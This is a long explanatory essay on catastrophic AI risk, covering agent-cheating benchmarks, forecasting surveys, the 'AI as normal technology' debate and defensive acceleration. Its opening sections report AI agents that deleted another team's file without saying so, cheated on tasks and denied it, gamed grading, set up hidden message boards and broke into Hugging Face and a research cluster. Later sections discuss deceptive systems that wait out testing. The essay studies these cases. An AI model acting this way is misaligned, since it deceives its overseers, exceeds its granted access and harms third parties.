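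In December, the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

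Such a wide gap is encouraging because it suggests that developers can do a great deal about cheating. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work agents do, and a model would also score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never in the other 24. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks also may not carry over to hard ones. GPT-6 Astra, the model that attacked outsiders in 32% of AISI's scenarios, is an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

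### Early warnings or repaired faults?

Some observers see the July incidents mainly as careless testing. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models attacked real targets after AISI gave them open internet access and removed their filters. He was more surprised that AISI had not isolated them. Several facts support this reading. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. OpenAI found that its model was over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure under the instructions and controls used in its public products. If OpenAI's current monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

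OpenAI nevertheless calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents involving the company's own models to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Better isolation would address only the poor security.

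"Found and fixed" also oversimplifies what happened at OpenAI. One of its teams had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Their repair of the affected service incidentally erased the message board, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI has also improved its monitors with hindsight, so their success on this incident probably overstates how well they would do on the next.

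Most of these events are "deviations", the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. The Hugging Face attack was somewhat worse, since it lasted for days and led OpenAI to pause some of its training. The incidents fit Carlsmith's expectation that some misaligned systems will act too early, fail, and give people a chance to respond. They cannot rule out the possibility, raised by MIRI, that a more capable system might wait, because a system that was waiting successfully would not appear in a list of incidents.

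### What forecasters have estimated

A forecast of catastrophe has to cover every step of the argument, including steps for which there is no direct evidence. The best-known early estimates are in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from various causes over the next century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records at predicting world events, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The table gives the median answers for specialists in each field.

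| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: human extinction by 2100 | Specialists: human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | about 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | about 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Ord's figures include permanent collapse and disempowerment as well as extinction, which explains part of the gap. AI is the largest risk in all three columns, but Ord rated it a hundred times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while both groups in the tournament rated it about five times as high. Months of debate did little to narrow the disagreement between the superforecasters and the specialists.

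The researchers later checked some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so, which is a weak reason to put less weight on their low estimate of the risk from AI. It is weak because people who did well on the short-range questions weren't clearly more or less worried about extinction than the others.

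In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each time, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The last survey had 2,778 respondents, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Oddly, the median stayed at 5% while AI changed so much. Many respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

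Respondents to these surveys gave inconsistent answers when the wording changed. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10%, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. Respondents also expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but not to be able to do every occupation until 2116. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2% among people who answered in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million among people who answered in odds after seeing examples of other rare events.

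Even careful forecasters have no track record of predicting human extinction, whereas weather forecasters make thousands of predictions and learn from their errors. Betting can't reward accuracy either, since nobody could collect on a correct bet. Survey respondents are also not a random sample. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and people may study AI risk because they already fear it. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them have read the same few arguments.

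All these expert estimates predate the 2026 incidents and the models involved. Experts who have spoken more recently are often more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Both know the technology extremely well, but they are judging events without precedent. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, said the same month that he did not expect full automation of work until about 2040.

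In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This concern matters for what governments can do, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

A survey may be more useful for finding out why experts disagree. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least. Perhaps people find the arguments persuasive once they study them, or perhaps only people who are already worried study them. Field found that the experts fell broadly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an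 agent people might not be able to control.

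## Is AI an ordinary technology after all?

The best case for treating AI as an ordinary technology comes from people who see AI as a tool and argue that humans will decide how much power it gets, however capable it becomes. This argument does not require AI to stop improving. AI progress in 2026 has exceeded several sceptical predictions about what AI would be able to do, but it has weakened this argument less.

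### Capability without power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't mean trivial. They reject the usual idea of superintelligence because they doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than people who work with its help.

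Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. For humans to lose control, however, capable systems would have to acquire power and then use it against human interests. Alignment researchers try to prevent the harmful use, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from acquiring the power, using methods engineers already know. For example, security staff give a program access only to the files its task requires, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Auditors can examine a system before its release, and monitoring software can alert a person when something looks wrong, so nobody has to approve every decision. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two write that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard.

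People who see AI as an ordinary technology expect society to have plenty of time to adapt. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and firms and laws have to change around it. Nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, electricity had hardly affected measured productivity, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they could not safely learn by trial and error on the road. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious about adopting AI. One program for detecting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

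The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence takes over and kills everyone, denies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control could replace alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if it is unlike any earlier invention. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* notes that people turned to mental work when machines replaced their muscles, and asks what they would turn to if AI did that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

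Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on wide adoption. A criminal needs only one copy of a model, even if hospitals may need twenty years to change their habits. A model can also be dangerous before its release, though Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Those agents took access that nobody had given them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gave it access to anything important. The remedies were ordinary ones, such as better isolation and monitoring, so the attack is evidence that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, not that it is impossible.

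Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to help, because unreliable AI loses customers. Among self-driving companies, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Regulators also still apply pressure. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure. But car crashes happen in public and are easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies have faced less pressure because it is so hard to trace a social harm to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rival armies may have the strongest reasons to hurry.

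### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that AI would want power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends come from somewhere else. In his account, humans like to dominate because natural selection favoured competitive ancestors, and AI has no such ancestry.

People who fear a takeover already accept most of this, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. They expect AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, even one as modest as passing a test, which is what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do.

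Pinker also finds it absurd that people would be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. This is a good answer to stories about machines that take orders too literally, but a weaker one to the possibility of a system that understands what its testers want and behaves well until the tests are over. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to help catch it, though engineers have not yet solved the problem.

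In the autumn of 2026, Pinker's scepticism led to a public quarrel with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and published an open letter in the magazine Quillette instead. Among other things, he argued that predictions of doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can rise from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He wrote that any real system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

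Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. Alexander argues that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has given a good reason to expect this just below human ability. Alexander also thinks a general scale of intelligence is real. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found the same pattern in rats and across animal species. Newer AI models have likewise improved at translation, poetry and political forecasting together, often without specific training in each.

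Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022, when chatbots could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. In 2023, Pinker noted that chatbots could not infer that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

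Alexander is clearly more convincing about capability. Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to dismiss, because mathematics is the field where it matters least. A mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, but a new drug still has to be tested in patients, and a plan to seize power would have to work on real people at the first attempt.

Pinker returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he ridiculed the ending of *AI 2027*. In that scenario an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then infects nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker pointed out that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But that was the most likely year for the advanced AI to arrive, and the killing in the story happens in mid-2030. Pinker also cited Alexander's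 estimates, which put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

### Runaway self-improvement

Many accounts of superintelligence rely on AI that improves itself. As Riley Harris explains in a summary of the debate, each improvement would make the system better at finding the next one, so after many rounds it could be far more intelligent than any human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this idea rests on assumptions about growth that have too little support, and that the best-known philosophical defences of it fail.

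The result depends on whether improvements become harder to find. If every round of self-improvement raised a system's ability by 50%, ten rounds would make it 58 times as capable. If the first round added 50%, the next 25%, and each later round half as much as the one before, the system would never reach two and a half times its original ability. The record of other technologies suggests that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

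Chip density still kept doubling, because companies kept hiring researchers. If AI could do research, companies could add researchers much more easily by copying it. Growth could then speed up if the supply of AI researchers rose faster than the difficulty of the work, unless computing power for experiments ran short first. There is now some evidence on this. AI writes most of the leading companies' code, and Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* study found that models' efficiency in choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The study covered eight research tasks and did not measure how quickly the remaining problems are getting harder. Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but still partly valid.

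A slower rise in AI capabilities would not remove the danger either. Neither Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument nor Alexander's reply to Pinker depends on a sudden jump. If Thorstad is right, people will have more time and more warnings. Thorstad would spend that time on other problems, and in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* names poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

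Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a system cannot get around slow drug trials or cautious regulators by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a project to investigate whether an AI could exterminate humanity if it tried. Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy. Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

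Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of germs might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. The most alarming result was that some industrial gases trap so much more heat than carbon dioxide that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live.

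The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks developers could build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting AI down, because people would give up its benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster.

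The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that took control in the same way could then take its time deciding what to do with its subjects. The group also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods the RAND team thought of.

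Vermeer's team did limit itself to extinction, so its findings have little bearing on irreversible disempowerment. The Dutch example is also limited, because countries that had kept fighting Germany freed the Netherlands in 1945. A surrender to AI would be permanent only if nobody outside its control could reverse it, which would be much harder for the AI to achieve than frightening one country.

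### Danger from AI that obeys

Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever used it, and that both sides pay too much attention to whether AI will rebel. He fears that an obedient AI would give someone a "recipe for ruin", his name for a cheap and simple technology that could kill more than 90% of people. People who find robot rebellions silly may therefore dismiss existential risk for a bad reason, and Nielsen gives Pinker's irritation with the paperclip story as an example.

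Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects such refusals to break down as the technology spreads. Some of the knowledge needed to cure diseases can also be used to cause them, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Armies and some open-source groups will want models without these restrictions. Removing the restrictions from a published model is also cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining one to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

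A recipe would also need someone willing to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked.

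Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. They would focus on controlling materials and equipment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey of RAND argue that current models already make biological attacks more likely. They dispute the assumption in many safety assessments that written instructions are not enough without hands-on experience, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

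Nielsen thinks that people who want to reduce the danger should usually work on laws, institutions and defences rather than alignment research, because companies will always pay for work that makes their products behave. Training with human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped to develop, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success helped start the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs some but will not reach the Olympics by training only that.

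His colleague Steve Byrnes objected that if one AI came to dominate all others, everything would depend on whether it was aligned. Nielsen accepts that alignment would matter in that case, but expects companies to supply plenty of it anyway. This is doubtful, since the incidents of 2026 happened at companies that spend heavily on alignment, or involved their models, and Christiano himself now warns of a takeover. Nielsen also acknowledges that he can't show that a recipe for ruin exists. He has persuaded few people to worry less about rebellion, and perhaps he should not persuade more, but his argument gives those who find rebellion implausible a separate reason for concern.

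### Resilience or prevention

Like Nielsen, Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous AI to spread, and they think it would be hopeless to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. Many organisations know how to build it, and training a given model keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher surveillance to prevent others from building it. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit the harm from unforeseeable shocks.

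Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and compare it to an asteroid. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements showed that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor think that research could similarly reveal whether the risk from misaligned AI is zero. They would fund this research but don't think a government should restrict people's freedom because of a danger that reasonable people can doubt.

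The comparison supports research, but astronomers could track YR4 for years without making a collision more likely, while AI researchers have to build more capable systems to find out how such systems behave. If the danger is real, building them may cause the disaster.

### Which predictions have held up?

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor agree on with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, only faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The statement includes several predictions that people can already check, and the table adds some of the sceptics'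 own.

| Prediction | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models will go on failing at simple reasoning | Pinker | Wrong |
| AI may match the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Both camps | Largely true already |
| AI will not discover new science by itself before 2029 | Both camps | Wrong, at least in mathematics |
| AI will not work alone for long periods before strong AGI | Both camps | Doubtful, since agents now do a day's skilled work or more |
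| AI will still fail at some simple everyday tasks | Both camps | Holding |
| The main economic effects will take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor | Holding so far |
| AI will not do much better than trained people at political forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor | Unsettled |

Both camps underestimated AI. One test they named was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

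The prediction of slow economic change has done better. Output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But this can't settle the dispute, because the *AI 2027* team also expects ordinary effects until strong AGI arrives. Both sides would predict a year in which AI does brilliant mathematics and productivity hardly changes. In the Asterisk statement, the team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, a few years later than they had thought that April. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, because they believe that such AI would have to learn slowly from experience in the real world.

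### Three meanings of "different"

The claim that AI differs from other technologies can be about the scale of the harm, the mechanism that causes it, or the policy it calls for.

If AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, it differs in scale from most technologies, which could not. Engineered diseases may belong in the same class, so AI is not necessarily unique. RAND's work suggests that quick extinction would be difficult to cause, but it doesn't rule out permanent disempowerment. People can take the risks seriously without expecting the worst. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on AI with human-level generality, calls the thesis that everyone will die "extremely incorrect" but agrees that developers are proceeding without adequate care.

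AI causes harm differently from other dangerous technologies if it can itself pursue aims and work against the people trying to correct it. The incidents of 2026 are small-scale evidence that it can, and no germ or bomb has done anything similar. Nielsen thinks this difference matters less than people suppose, because a human with an obedient AI could do the same damage.

Neither of these directly settles whether AI needs a different policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* holds that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy precisely because AI is not normal, since a country that slowed its defences would be at the mercy of its adversaries. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team that alignment remains unsolved, that today's AI should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should test advanced models, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress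 in secret. The two sides disagree over measures such as publishing powerful models for anyone to use. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour this because it spreads power and helps defenders, but acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

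## What is defensive acceleration meant to do, and how?

Defensive acceleration is meant to make attacks fail more often, so that people can stay safe without giving anyone sweeping power over them. Buterin wants this protection to work against criminals, governments and AI systems. Others had already proposed speeding up defences, but his condition that nobody gain such power changes which defences are worth having.

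### From Bostrom to Buterin

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an early attempt to make war impractical. The Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack. Although they promoted defence, they also favoured an authoritarian social order.

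Bostrom named the modern version "differential technological development" in 2002. He doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could prevent every violation. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still works if a few factories break it, but a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps over the order. Bostrom therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while holding back biological weapons.

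Some of Bostrom's conclusions were very different from Buterin's. He wanted to speed up surveillance, because it would make regulations easier to enforce, and superintelligence, because it could advise on policy and help people build other defences sooner. He also thought that responsible states should be ready to use force, as a last resort, against a country that refused to regulate an extremely dangerous technology. People who agree on putting defences first can therefore still disagree about what to build, depending on which danger they fear most and whom they trust.

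Sandberg also worked on *Differential technology development*, a 2022 paper in which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues present the idea as a principle for governments and others who influence research. A technology can lower risk by reducing the harm from another technology or by serving as a safer substitute for it. Governments already apply the principle when they favour low-emission energy to limit climate change.

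Buterin called his 2023 version a rebranding of this idea. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) added that tools for survival often also help people thrive. For example, a cheap portable scanner that helps doctors treat blood clots or cancer might also help connect brains to computers.

### How cheaper defence could protect freedom

Suppose a criminal gang can spend $30,000 on a hacking attack that has a 50% chance of stealing $100,000. On average it will gain $20,000. If better software cuts its chance of success to 25%, it will lose $5,000 on average and has no reason to try. By deterring the gang, the software prevents even attacks that would have succeeded despite it. It would not deter people who want destruction for its own sake, such as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, though it could still stop some of their attempts.

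Buterin cares at least as much about the political effect. When attacks are easy, frightened people look for a strong protector, and he expects this to lead eventually to rule by the strongest. Good defences reduce the demand for protectors. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, officials have less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

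Buterin's favourite example in *My techno-optimism* is Switzerland, where the cantons, or provinces, hold much of the power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and many people don't know who the president is. He attributes much of this to the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppes, where open ground favoured conquest and, in his view, bad government.

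But mountains also protect local strongmen. Afghanistan is mountainous too, and its government is not liberal. Buterin acknowledges that local rulers are freer to steal and oppress when a central ruler is far away. Defences that make a free community harder to conquer also make a tyrant harder for outsiders to remove.

Research on war gives his argument qualified support. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and any war is large. When attackers have a very large advantage,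 war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. From that starting point, a modest improvement in defence could make matters worse, even if a larger one would make them better. This result has less bearing on extinction, since a quick victory by the attacker would not reduce the harm.

### The four fields

Buterin divides defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He subdivides the first by size, into large physical things and biology, and the second by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

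| Field | Main threats | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, disasters, broken supply chains | Missile defence, local energy, backup communications |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, where the attacker is usually obvious | Secure operating systems, security chips, cryptography |
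| Information | Scams and manipulation, where people may dispute who is attacking | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

In the physical field, he thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more attention than it gets, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from the blasts and initial radiation. He praises the satellite service Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. But Starlink also made Ukraine dependent on the single company that runs it, SpaceX, so the example meets his test for defence much better than his test for decentralisation.

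Cryptography often meets both. A zero-knowledge proof proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A voter could use one to prove that they hold a valid passport from a certain country, and have not already voted, without revealing their name. A website could use one to keep out fake accounts without collecting a list of its users. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, also avoids a central judge. It displays the notes that win approval from people across the political spectrum, instead of those with the most votes.

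Buterin's 2025 essay has a story set in 2042 that combines several of these defences. A new virus appears that could have been five times worse than Covid. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry devices that detect the virus in a room. Nobody orders a lockdown, but 60% of people wear masks when their devices beep and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak dies away in two months.

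If each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that to 1.5, other measures have to prevent only a little more than a third of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink. If 60% of infected people follow the advice, they can achieve this by cutting the number of people they infect by about 56%. Defences built into ordinary life can therefore prevent many of the infections that governments might otherwise use force to prevent.

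Nielsen thinks it will be surprisingly hard to decide which technologies count as defensive, because most have more than one use. Many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. A government could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear and compares "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue about its limits.

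### Why more investment can help attackers first

Even a clearly defensive technology may not help defenders if attackers improve as well. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when both sides invest more. One of its models concerns software flaws, which an attacker can exploit only if the defenders have not already found them.

Suppose a program has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. If the attacker makes an effort of A and the defenders make an effort of D, with neither above ten, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

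A × (10 − D) / 10

A is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the formula is the share of flaws the defenders have missed. The table gives the results when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the attacker can use | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching helps the attacker. At high levels, the defenders have found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions, because an army can fill the gaps in its line as it grows. They suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was one reason its main fortifications did not cover the Belgian border.

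AI tools that look for flaws increase the effort of both attackers and defenders. The model gives more reason for optimism about the eventual outcome than about the years before it, when attackers could gain more than defenders. Defensive acceleration would try to put defenders ahead during those years. If attackers make an effort of five and defenders an effort of eight, the attackers can expect one usable flaw instead of 2.5.

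The model assumes that the two sides search independently and that programmers add no new flaws. If AI tools tend to lead both sides to the same flaws, defenders will do better than the table suggests. If programmers create flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders will never reach the safe end of the table. The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders find it, although many organisations take months to install fixes.

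In some fields, extra investment may favour attackers indefinitely. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying an incoming missile. If both sides fire ten missiles, two of the attacker's will get through on average, and if both fire a hundred, twenty will. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Whether defenders can ever cover all the gaps therefore has to be assessed separately for each of Buterin's fields.

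*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to predictions that an oil shortage would destroy civilisation. High oil prices gave companies a reason to find more oil, and damaging attacks may similarly give people a reason to invest in defence. But this correction only works if people survive the attacks and have enough time to invest. The historical record is also less reassuring than it may seem, because, as *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out, the number of deaths in conflict does not measure the balance. For example, a country might hold back from an easy attack for fear of retaliation.

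### Giving up one element at a time

Buterin defends his combination of defence, decentralisation and acceleration by asking what would happen if people gave up one of them.

If supporters of defensive acceleration gave up defence, they would be left with spreading powerful technology widely and developing it as fast as possible. This might keep any one group from ruling the world. But if attack remained easy, the world would constantly risk catastrophe, or someone might offer protection and then never give up power. Spreading AI widely would also do little to stop humans as a whole from losing power to it.

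Giving up decentralisation could mean accepting something like the "freedom tag" in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a device that everyone wears and constantly uploads video and sound for computers to check. Buterin objects that the people at the centre can themselves be the danger. During Covid, the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, although its origin remains disputed. These cases are good reasons to distrust a single authority, but they don't show that decentralised groups would do better. The WHO also led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which needed worldwide cooperation.

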